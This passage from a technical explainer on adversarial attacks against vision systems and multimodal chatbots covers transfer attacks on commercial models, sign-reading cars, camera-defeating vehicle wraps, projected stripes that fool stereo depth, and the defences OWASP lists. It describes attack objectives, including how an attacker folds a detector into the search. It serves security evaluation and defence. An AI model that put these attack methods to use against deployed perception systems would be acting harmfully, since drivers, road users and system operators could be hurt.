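| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 70% | 48% | 16% |
| M-Attack-V2 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 99% | 88% | 48% |

Newer models are not reliably harder to attack. The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The later study used a different model as its judge, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. Models that reason before they answer are also vulnerable. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of pictures against OpenAI's o3, which sometimes detected odd marks in a picture and still described the target.

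A similarity threshold of 0.3 is lenient. The judge's scale in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) defines a score of 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme but different descriptions. The lowest threshold for success in that study is 0.5. Its attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 on 60.8% of pictures at that threshold, 40.8% at 0.6 and 31.8% at 0.7. At a threshold of 0.9, which requires nearly the same description, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports success rates of only 0.6% to 2.6% for M-Attack on three commercial reasoning models.

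The right threshold depends on the harm. An attacker who wants a model to describe a tank as an ambulance needs to change only one word, so "at least one keyword" may be strict enough if the keyword is the right one. An attacker who wants the model to give a detailed false account of a scene needs most of the details to appear in the output, and the rates in the last column are closer to that attacker's chances.

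*SGHA-Attack* (2026), which also limits changes to 16 brightness steps, scored the same altered pictures for both untargeted and targeted success. On GPT-4o, 97% of the pictures produced a wrong description and 79% produced a description of the target. On Claude 3.5, the figures were 67% and 26%. With half the perturbation limit, they fell to 61% and 20% on GPT-4o, and to 25% and 3% on Claude 3.5. The gap that Liu and colleagues found in 2016 remains, and it is proportionally wider when the perturbation limit is smaller or the model is harder to fool.

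Success rates from different papers are a poor basis for ranking attacks. *SGHA-Attack* reports a targeted success rate of 47% for M-Attack on GPT-4o, half the rate M-Attack's inventors reported, but it used different targets and a different judge. Zhao and colleagues tested SGHA-Attack on three newer models and measured 1% to 3%. Each study finds that its own attack is the best. The change of models can explain part of the drop, but researchers also have little reason to tune a rival's method carefully.

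An untargeted attack can have a lower success rate than a targeted one if the tests differ. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both pictures and their captions and asked commercial models whether the two matched. Its best attack succeeded 49.5% of the time on GPT-5 Mini, a lower rate than that of the targeted attack on GPT-5.4 at a threshold of 0.5. The rule about the smallest change still holds, because it compares two goals for the same model, picture and limit.

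Success rates for targeted attacks are still rising. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 21.5 percentage points above the best earlier attack in its comparison. An operator can no longer assume that an outsider can only cause random errors, as the 2016 results might have suggested.

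### What to test in a speed-sign reader

Suppose a company's cars use a camera to read speed-limit signs and adjust their speed to match. A vandal could put stickers on a sign. If a car then reads a "50" sign as "30", it drives slowly and holds up the traffic behind it. If it reads "80", it may speed up and hit someone.

The table shows invented distances for one "50" sign, in the form of the smallest change per value that produces each wrong answer.

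| Wrong answer | Smallest change per value |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 120 | 0.09 |

In an untargeted test with a limit of 8/255, or 0.031, the reader fails on this sign. But the only error within that limit is "30", which is harmless, so the result overstates the danger. With a limit of 0.055, an attacker can also reach "80". An untargeted attack may still end at "30", the nearest wrong answer, and a tester who then checks whether the error was dangerous would record a harmless one and understate the danger.

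A targeted test with a single target can make the reader look safer than it is. If the tester chooses "120", the reader appears safe up to 0.09. Choosing the target at random averages over easy and hard targets, while a real attacker would choose the easiest one that serves their purpose.

The operator should therefore use a set of targets. If H is the set of harmful answers, here 80, 100 and 120, the attack looks for a picture that makes one of them win:

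maximise (highest score in H − highest score outside H)

The attack succeeds when this difference is above zero. The smallest change that achieves this is the distance to the nearest member of H, which is 0.05 for this sign. This distance can never be less than the untargeted distance. A simpler test is to target each harmful answer separately and count the sign as failed if any attack works.

The set of harmful answers depends on the sign and the road. On a motorway, a car that reads "120" as "30" may brake hard in fast traffic, so the set should include "30". A car that misses the sign when it enters a 50 zone from a 100 zone may carry on at 100, so the operator should also test whether stickers can hide a sign from the detector. The operator has to write these sets down before the test, or they will be tempted to call every error harmless.

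The model runs in the car, where a buyer can try to extract the weights, so the operator should run a white-box test. A transfer test with the same harmful answers would show how much the product relies on keeping the weights secret. Both tests should let the attacker change only the surface of the sign, and the pattern has to work from a moving car.

An attack's success rate would differ noticeably depending on whether its goal was untargeted or targeted. In the randomly cropped stop-sign pictures of Eykholt and colleagues, both classifiers misclassified the sign much more often than they gave the speed limit the attacker had chosen.

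An untargeted white-box attack is still worth running first because it takes little compute. If a strong one finds no error on a sign, a harmful error within the same limit is unlikely, and the tester can focus on signs where the attack succeeded.

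## Attacks on perception systems in use

Stickers that make a speed-sign reader output "80" for one camera frame do not necessarily make the car speed up. The car processes many frames as it approaches the sign, its software may discard a brief error, and the driver may notice. Reports of attacks often fail to distinguish between misreading a sign and changing the car's speed.

### From an error to harm

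An attack on a perception system can support four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example with a stop sign | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model errs on a frame | The detector misses the sign in one picture | The model's output with and without the pattern |
| The system keeps the error | The car's software still has no stop sign on record when the car reaches the junction | The system's output over a whole approach |
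| The product acts on the error | The dashboard shows no sign, or the car does not brake | The product's behaviour |
| Harm follows | The car hits someone in the junction | A record of an injury or a loss |

The chance of harm is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step has happened:

P(harm) = P(error) × P(kept) × P(action) × P(harm after action)

In a made-up example, an attack fools the model 80% of the time and the other three probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.05. Multiplying all four shows that the attack causes harm in 0.6% of attempts. The original experiments with the stop-sign stickers, the turtle and the toaster patch measured only P(error), the probability that the model is fooled.

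### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether printed attacks from research papers work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each with a camera that reads traffic signs and a display that shows them to the driver. To protect the makers, they listed five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but did not say which four they tested.

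The researchers wanted to hide a sign from the models inside the cars. They knew nothing about those models, so they used transfer attacks, with the public detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. They chose three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests. These were the later version of the stop-sign stickers by Eykholt and colleagues and two methods which the researchers call SIB and FTE. None of the three had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better.

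Two of the cars could detect stop signs and three could detect 25 mph speed-limit signs, including one that could detect both. The researchers tested these five pairs of car and sign with three methods and two surrogates, making 30 combinations, and tested each combination three times. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed unaltered signs every time.

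Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed on every run. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car on every run, although that car still recognised the speed-limit signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models.

An attack's success on one car is therefore poor evidence that it will work on another. FTE had fooled a commercial car of an unnamed model in its inventors' tests, but it failed in all ten of its combinations here. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had also reported consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition. Poor transfer in earlier tests doesn't rule out success either, since one of the two successful attacks used a method that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper.

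Three runs per combination is a small number. By the formula needed for Shrestha and colleagues' decal test, three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues expect that a few more runs would have changed the results little, because the car gets many chances to detect the sign during each approach. Daylight also affects the attacks, and it would have changed during a much longer test.

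They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it uses the market share of all five listed brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that every model of a brand has the same system.

In the experiment, a printed pattern made a finished product fail to display a stop sign. The experiment does not show that a car failed to brake, and the driver could still see the sign through the windscreen.

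### How a stored sign changes the odds

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still stored the sign after 60 seconds, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, a design the researchers call spatial memorization.

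This makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single detection anywhere on the approach is enough for the car to store it. It makes it easier to fake a sign, because the attacker needs only one false detection. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in stretch j with probability fⱼ. Then

P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

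P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If the attack works half the time in each of five stretches, independently of the others, a real sign stays hidden through all five 3% of the time, and a fake one appears in at least one 97% of the time. Success is usually reported as an average over all frames, which is 50% in both cases and so doesn't show this difference.

The researchers then printed the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors against research detectors from up to 30 metres away. They used the formula to estimate the attacks' success over a whole approach at 25 to 35 mph.

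| Method | White-box, average over frames | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

In the white-box test, the stickers by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. A car that stores the signs it detects would have detected this one before reaching the junction. Another version of SIB fakes a sign. Its success rate, estimated by the same method, was 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% after transfer, far higher than for hiding.

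Each white-box figure comes from a single detector, while each transfer figure is an average over six others, which a few easy targets can raise. The higher transfer figures for two of the methods over a whole approach therefore don't show that an attacker does better without the weights.

Storing signs does not fully explain the cars' results, however. The one car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign detection, and the car on which two attacks succeeded did store them. Differences between the cars' models must also matter, but outsiders cannot examine them.

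The formula also treats the stretches as independent. If the lighting helps the attack throughout the approach, successes will cluster in the same run, and the sign will stay hidden more often than the formula predicts.

Speed matters too. The number of stretches is

m = d / (v · t)

where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. With a distance of 30 metres and a time of one second, there are about 13 stretches at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack that works 80% of the time in each stretch would hide the sign in 5% of approaches at the lower speed and 61% at the higher one. The slow rooftop test was therefore probably harder for the attacker than an ordinary road would be, and 6.7% may understate the risk.

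### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles and read their number plates. More than 5,000 US law enforcement agencies use its technology, according to the company's figures in Circuit Magazine. The software also records features such as make, colour and roof racks, so it can help identify a car without the plate.

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security professional, presented a test of a pattern meant to stop detection software from recognising a car. He and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with the pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective." The security company Bitdefender reported that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing,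 and that Swearingen had difficulty with the wheels.

The video, which came out around the start of September, shows a weaker result. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera's software was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. The camera still detected the car with the pattern on its bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera kept triggering until the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

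Swearingen says the camera does not save a photo if its confidence is below 75%. This would explain how a modest drop in confidence can keep a car out of the records, but the figure comes from him, not Flock. Carscoops quotes no reply from the company in this article or in its August report, *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell*.

If the video is accurate, a product in use failed to take a picture that it would normally take, which is more than an error on one frame. But neither article gives the number of passes or a success rate, or mentions a control such as a Yaris with a plain wrap over its bodywork and windows. Covering the windows removes a feature of all ordinary cars, so a plain wrap might have lowered the confidence too. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, ordinary decals hid almost as many vehicles from detectors as optimised ones did. The Yaris test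 therefore does not show how much the pattern contributed.

It is also unclear how much Swearingen knew about the target. His software generates a pattern, tests it on detectors and adjusts it, and he says he has run about 31 million tests. TechSpot reports that the patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock. The hamradio.my blog post *DarkCogswell* (2026) says that some of the test models came from cameras in use. If Flock's model was among them, Swearingen was working with a copy of the target; otherwise, the wrap was a transfer attack.

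Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East (*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?*, 2026) that he considers beating a single model a solved problem but is still looking for one pattern that works across many. Defeating 11 detectors therefore does not mean that one pattern defeats them all. He keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them, which also prevents independent researchers from testing them.

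Swearingen also sells clothing with such patterns, through a crowdfunding campaign that had raised more than $40,000. The security expert Bruce Schneier worried that this kind of clothing is mostly for show. "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology," he wrote in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026).

### Stripes that shift depth

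Many robots and some cars estimate distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the shift between them gives its distance:

Z = f · B / s

Here Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and s is the shift in pixels. To measure the shift, the software has to find the same point in both pictures. Stripes make this difficult because every stripe looks like the next one.

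Suppose f · B is 100, so that an object 10 metres away has a shift of 10 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every two pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 12 or 8 pixels. The object would seem to be 8.3 or 12.5 metres away. For an object at 20 metres, the same two-pixel error gives a distance of 14.3 or 33.3 metres.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control how far away real obstacles appear to stereo cameras. They trace the weakness to how these cameras sample pixels and how manufacturers calibrate them. The attack needs no gradients or surrogate model. They tested it on two standard matching algorithms, three deep learning models, a model that combines stereo images with laser measurements, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the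 ZED2, they made an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it seem closer than it was. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

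Causing emergency braking is easier than hiding a stop sign from a car that stores the signs it detects. A brief error is enough to trigger braking, as it is to make the car register a fake sign, but hiding a stop sign requires the attack to succeed during the whole approach.

This experiment came closer to causing harm than the others, because the driving software acted on the error. However, the real-vehicle tests took place at a controlled site, and a car on sale may differ from the driving framework, for example by checking the distance with radar. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, said that sudden braking could endanger the vehicles behind, but the tests did not include a collision. Making an obstacle seem farther away could be even more dangerous, because the car might brake too late, but the reported braking test only made the obstacle seem closer.

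Optimised patterns can also mislead stereo cameras. *DepthVanish* (2025) designed patches that make a surface seem far away and tested them on deep learning models and an Intel RealSense camera. The printed patches still worked on the models but caused smaller errors than in the digital tests.

Rampazzi pointed out that regular patterns such as the bars of a fence can cause the same error without an attacker. The car brakes in both cases, but only the projected pattern is input manipulation under OWASP's definition. Because the error can occur naturally, manufacturers have a reason to fix the fault even if no attacker ever exploits it.

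### Camouflage for a whole vehicle

A flat patch works badly from the side, so some researchers design a pattern for a vehicle's entire surface. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to design one pattern that would hide a vehicle from detectors they had not used in the design. This is a transfer attack built on several surrogate detectors. Like the designers of the 3D-printed turtle, they adjusted the pattern over many simulated views, which they generated in CARLA. For each view, they computed every surrogate's gradient with respect to the pattern and combined the results.

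The gradients may point in conflicting directions. The researchers measure this with the cosine similarity

S = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ × ‖g₂‖)

which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 1) have a similarity of −0.71. Their sum is (1, 2), so most of the change that each model calls for in the first value has cancelled out.

The researchers choose surrogates whose gradients are neither nearly identical nor strongly opposed. Nearly identical surrogates add little because a pattern that fools one will fool the others, while strongly opposed ones undo each other's changes. The researchers also realign conflicting gradients before adding them up. They report that their pattern transfers better to unfamiliar detectors than earlier camouflage does. With additional models in the design, it can also mislead systems that label every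 pixel or estimate depth from a single picture.

The researchers report experiments, in simulation and in the real world, on whether the pattern fools vision models, but none on how a product reacts. The study therefore supports only the claim that models err on individual pictures. The Yaris test involved a product in use but gave no success rate. A convincing test of vehicle camouflage would need to involve a product in use, report a success rate, and include a plain wrap for comparison.

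### Whether criminals use such patterns

Criminals have misled vision systems with methods that don't require searching for a weakness in the model. In the clearest example, tax fraudsters replaced a camera feed with a made-up video. Other people wore masks during ID.me's checks. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal using an optimised pattern against a camera.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

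The researchers then studied a security company's detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that have been known for decades.

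In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an algorithm to search for weaknesses. The third-place team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so using fewer queries did not mean taking less time.

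Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers choose the cheapest method that reaches their goal, and that researchers pay too little attention to costs. Only three of 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences from four leading security conferences gave a cost in money.

The sample of 9,000 pages leaves out the most successful attacks, because the experts saw only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. A page that fooled it completely would have been labelled harmless and would not have reached them. Incident databases similarly miss attacks that no one notices or reports. Phishing pages are also easier to change and test than printed patterns for cameras, so findings about one may not apply to the other. The researchers write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

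Later work has added little direct evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examined case studies in MITRE's catalogue and found that attackers typically begin by finding a way to query the model without limit. Some of these cases are tests by researchers, and one concerns a data leak at the face recognition company Clearview AI that an attacker could have used, so they show what is possible more than what criminals do.

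The lack of confirmed cases is a reason to expect few such attacks today, but the difficulty that deters attackers may be decreasing. Swearingen, working from home, used AI to build his pattern generator and choose the best patterns. OWASP's exploitability score of 5 ("easy") already fits the projected stripes and the replaced camera feed better than it fits the sign patterns, which failed in 28 of 30 combinations.

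### Cheaper ways to cause the same failure

As Gilmer and colleagues pointed out, an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Human drivers may then miss it too. If attackers choose the easiest method, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, few will probably use a printed pattern.

The protests against Flock support this, because the protesters have a strong motive to defeat a vision system and use hand tools to do it. Circuit Magazine cites a review by the US broadcaster NPR that found vandalism of Flock cameras in at least 36 states. People have sawn down poles, painted over lenses and shot at cameras. One man in Minnesota regularly blocks a camera's view with a sign on a roof rake.

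Evidence is uneven for the usual claim that a pattern, unlike sabotage, lets an attacker deny the attack, reuse the pattern and escape notice.

Someone who uses an input manipulation attack can plausibly deny it. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says people who vandalise the cameras are committing a felony. Someone in a strangely patterned sweatshirt can say that they like the design. Stickers on a stop sign can pass for ordinary graffiti, but putting them there is still vandalism.

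Reusing a pattern on other cars has worked only within narrow limits. A pattern that hides a stop sign from one car will probably also hide it from others of the same model with the same software, so one design could affect thousands of vehicles. But the two patterns that worked for Wang and colleagues failed on the other car that could detect stop signs. A software update could also stop a pattern from working, so an attacker might have to redesign it, which removing the sign would avoid.

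Some patterns are easier for people to notice than others. Carscoops remarks that the Yaris would be easy to pick out of a million cars. Its August report describes a clear number-plate sticker by the journalist Benn Jordan that confuses plate-reading software but still lets people read the plate. A projected pattern may be the hardest to trace, because it can last only half a second and leaves nothing on the road for an investigator to find. However, someone has to bring a projector close enough to use it.

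A pattern can also affect some vision systems without affecting other systems or human drivers. Drivers still recognize a stop sign with stickers on it, so the attack is less harmful than removing the sign and less likely to prompt a repair. Such an attack could suit someone who wants to damage one manufacturer's reputation.

Sabotage also does not help an attacker who needs the system to keep working. If a stranger smashes a door camera, the door stays locked. To get in, they must make the model classify them as a resident or find another way through the door. The argument that attackers can more easily use sabotage is therefore strong for stop signs and roadside cameras, where they gain from a failure, but much weaker for face recognition, where they gain from a particular wrong answer. The confirmed crimes have also involved face recognition.

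## The defences OWASP lists, and which attackers they stop

OWASP recommends adversarial training, robust models and input validation against ML01. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) groups the published defences for image models into training the model on adversarial examples, detecting and rejecting altered pictures, and cleaning every picture before passing it to the model. OWASP's list leaves out cleaning. Researchers have broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences, so the tests in a defence's own paper are weak evidence that it works.

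### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it and use the altered pictures, with the right labels, as training data. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, give the standard objective, which puts a maximum inside a minimum:

min over w of E[ max L(w, x + r, y) ], with ‖r‖ ≤ ε

Here w is the model's weights, and E is the average over the training pictures x with their correct labels y. The attacker maximises the loss by choosing a perturbation r within the limit, and the developer chooses the weights that minimise this worst-case loss.

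Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as projected gradient descent:

1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures.
2. Attack each picture using the model's current weights.
3. Keep the right label on the altered picture.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures.
5. Repeat with the next batch, searching for new perturbations because the weights have changed.

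If the attack in step 2 takes seven iterations, the developer computes seven pixel gradients before each weight update, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that the method scales poorly to larger models and inputs, and that it may not protect against new kinds of attack. The defence may also fail under a different perturbation limit, as it did when Square Attack used an L2 limit against a digit network trained on L∞ perturbations.

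### Results on RobustBench

*RobustBench* ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. The table gives its best results for L∞ perturbations and the undefended models it lists for comparison.

| Pictures and limit | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Date of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best defended model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2024 |
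| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended model | 94.78% | 0% | – |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best defended model | 78.62% | 59.68% | December 2023 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Undefended model | 76.52% | 0% | – |

Adversarial training works within these limits, but the best CIFAR-10 model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack. Accuracy under attack is even lower on ImageNet, although the attacker may change each pixel value only half as much.

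The ranking's newest CIFAR-10 models for this limit dated from 2024 when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed it in July 2026. Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, with 75.28%, but RobustBench's table lists that model at 73.10%. A stronger attack found later could explain the difference.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The defended models in the table are much larger or more modern networks than the undefended ones beside them, which makes the defence seem to have almost no drawback. On ImageNet, the defended model is even more accurate on unaltered pictures. To isolate the defence's effect, Bunzel compared defended models with undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture.

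On average, the defended models were less accurate than undefended ones by 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 points on ImageNet. Bunzel had to use a related architecture for the comparison for more than half of the CIFAR-10 models, but the exact matches gave a similar gap of 7.92 points. If an undefended door camera is right 96% of the time, losing 7.6 points nearly triples its error rate, from 4% to 11.6%. More residents would have to wait outside, and undisguised strangers might get in more often.

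Some newer designs reduce this loss of ordinary accuracy by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. One of these, MixedNUTS, reaches 95.19% ordinary accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Compared with the best model, its robust accuracy is four points lower and its ordinary accuracy is one and a half points higher.

Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate in fog. In a demonstration on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, *RobustBench* reports 74.4% accuracy for the undefended model and 22.0% to 38.8% for three adversarially trained ones. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of damage to the picture, but it is an important one for a car or an outdoor camera.

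### Robust models and certified defences

Apart from adversarial training, OWASP's advice on robust models mentions only models with built-in "defense mechanisms", a phrase broad enough to include defences that do not work. The AI Exchange still lists gradient masking, which obscures the gradient, as a way to build a robust model, although it elsewhere calls the technique fragile if used alone. Athalye and colleagues defeated most of the gradient-masking defences they tested.

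Certified defences would distinguish OWASP's second recommendation from its others. They prove that no perturbation of a particular image within a stated limit changes the model's output. A single counterexample refutes such a guarantee, as Jung and Szyller point out. A robust accuracy of 73.71% already allows for many failures, so one counterexample would not refute it.

One method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. In the four-pixel cat picture, an attacker with a limit of 0.05 can set pixel 1 anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65 and pixel 2 anywhere from 0.35 to 0.45. The "cat" score exceeds the "lynx" score by pixel 1 minus pixel 2, which is at least 0.10, and exceeds the "dog" score by at least 0.35. The answer therefore stays "cat" whatever the attacker does within the limit.

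Cruder bounds can miss this. If the developer calculates each score's range separately, "cat" is at least 0.9 and "lynx" is at most 1.1. The ranges overlap, so they don't prove that the picture is safe, even though it is. In a deep network the error can build up from layer to layer, so developers train the network to keep the bounds tight.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. The product makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and outputs the most common answer. Moving the original picture slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a class with a large majority cannot lose it at once. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

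R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Jung and Szyller used σ = 0.25. With p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.58.

That distance is small. It allows a change of 2.7 brightness steps per value when spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, and less than half a step per value over a 224 by 224 picture. The guarantee does not cover turning even a single black pixel white, which is a change of 1.73.

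The product also has to estimate p by running the model many times. If the model labels all 100 noisy copies "stranger", p is at least 0.970 with 95% confidence, and the guaranteed distance is 0.47. If it gives the same label to all of 1,000 copies, the distance rises to 0.69. A door camera may have time for 1,000 runs, but a car that processes many frames a second probably does not.

Patches need a different kind of guarantee, because they can change a few pixels by any amount. One approach is to classify narrow vertical bands of the picture separately and choose the class with the most votes. Suppose the door camera uses 224 bands, each 20 pixels wide, with one starting at every column and the last ones wrapping round the edge. A patch 50 pixels wide can touch at most 50 + 20 − 1 = 69 of them. It can switch each of those votes from the leading class to a rival, narrowing the lead by two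 each time, so it can close a gap of at most 138 votes. If 182 bands vote "stranger", the lead is at least 140, and no patch of that width can change the result, wherever the attacker puts it. However, a narrow band shows only a sliver of a face, so the votes are less accurate. The AI Exchange also cites DetectorGuard, by Xiang and Mittal, which offers provable protection for object detectors against patches that hide an object.

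A certificate guarantees that the model's answer is stable, but the answer may be wrong. The AI Exchange cites work by Ghiasi and colleagues on adversarial examples with "spoofed" certificates. An attacker who changes a picture of a stranger by more than the certified limit can make the model's wrong answer stable too, so that the product certifies the stranger as "resident".

### Input validation

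The input validation that OWASP recommends can reject a file with the wrong size or values outside the permitted range. But a slightly perturbed picture of a cat passes these checks, because its size and values are still valid.

Comparing the picture with normal ones does not help much either. Two ordinary photographs of the same visitor might differ by an average of 20 brightness steps per value because the light changed or the visitor moved. Their L2 distance would then be at least 30, while a perturbation within 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 12.2. A distance check that accepts the ordinary variation will also accept the attack. The AI Exchange calls the detection of unusual input "often ineffective" against evasion.

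Patches are easier to spot because they concentrate a large change in one region, often with strong contrast and fine detail. A detector can search for such regions and cover them before the model classifies the image. Printed patches are harder to find than digital ones because the camera adds noise to the whole image. A detector may also flag an ordinary sticker or a patterned scarf.

More specialised detectors look for traces of an attack instead of general oddness. One method runs the model on the original picture and on a smoothed or compressed version. If the two answers differ strongly, the AI Exchange suggests using the answer for the distorted picture and, if desired, raising an alert. An attacker who knows about the check can include it in the search:

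minimise (loss on the chosen wrong answer) + λ · (detector's alarm score)

The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying undetected. The search then favours pictures that fool both the model and the detector.

Florian Tramèr proved in 2022 that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, in a paper that the AI Exchange cites. Suppose a detector works perfectly on some picture x, so that it accepts x itself and rejects every altered version within a distance ε that the model gets wrong. A developer could then build a robust classifier as follows:

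1. Take the picture to be classified, which an attacker may have moved up to ε/2 away from x.
2. Search within ε/2 of it for any picture that the detector accepts.
3. Output the model's answer for that picture.

The search always finds something, because x itself is in the range searched. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so if the detector accepts it, the model's answer is right. The search would take far too long in practice, but the argument can be used to test claims about detectors. A detector that protected 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255, well above the 73.71% on RobustBench. It is more likely that such a detector was tested against a weak attack.

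Detectors also raise false alarms. If 500 people a day come to the door and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, it produces about 1,800 false alarms a year. If there is only one real attack in that year, whoever checks the alarms will probably have stopped paying attention by the time it happens. The AI Exchange advises developers to measure the false alarm rate in normal use and set the detection threshold so that the rate is acceptable.

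### Controls around the model

OWASP's three preventive measures apply to the model and its input. The AI Exchange adds controls on the rest of the system, several of which are meant to disrupt the attacker's search for an input that fools the model.

A rate limit caps how often each user may query the model. If an attack needs Q queries, each account may send r queries per hour, and the attacker has k accounts, the attack takes

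T = Q / (k · r)

In the AI Exchange's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours, or seven days, at one query a minute. With ten accounts, the attacker would finish in 17 hours. The AI Exchange therefore also recommends capping queries overall and making accounts harder to create.

The delay depends heavily on the attack. The table applies the same limit to published attacks on Inception-v3, all with ε = 0.05.

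| Attack | Queries | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, with scores (Square Attack, average) | 197 | 3.3 hours |
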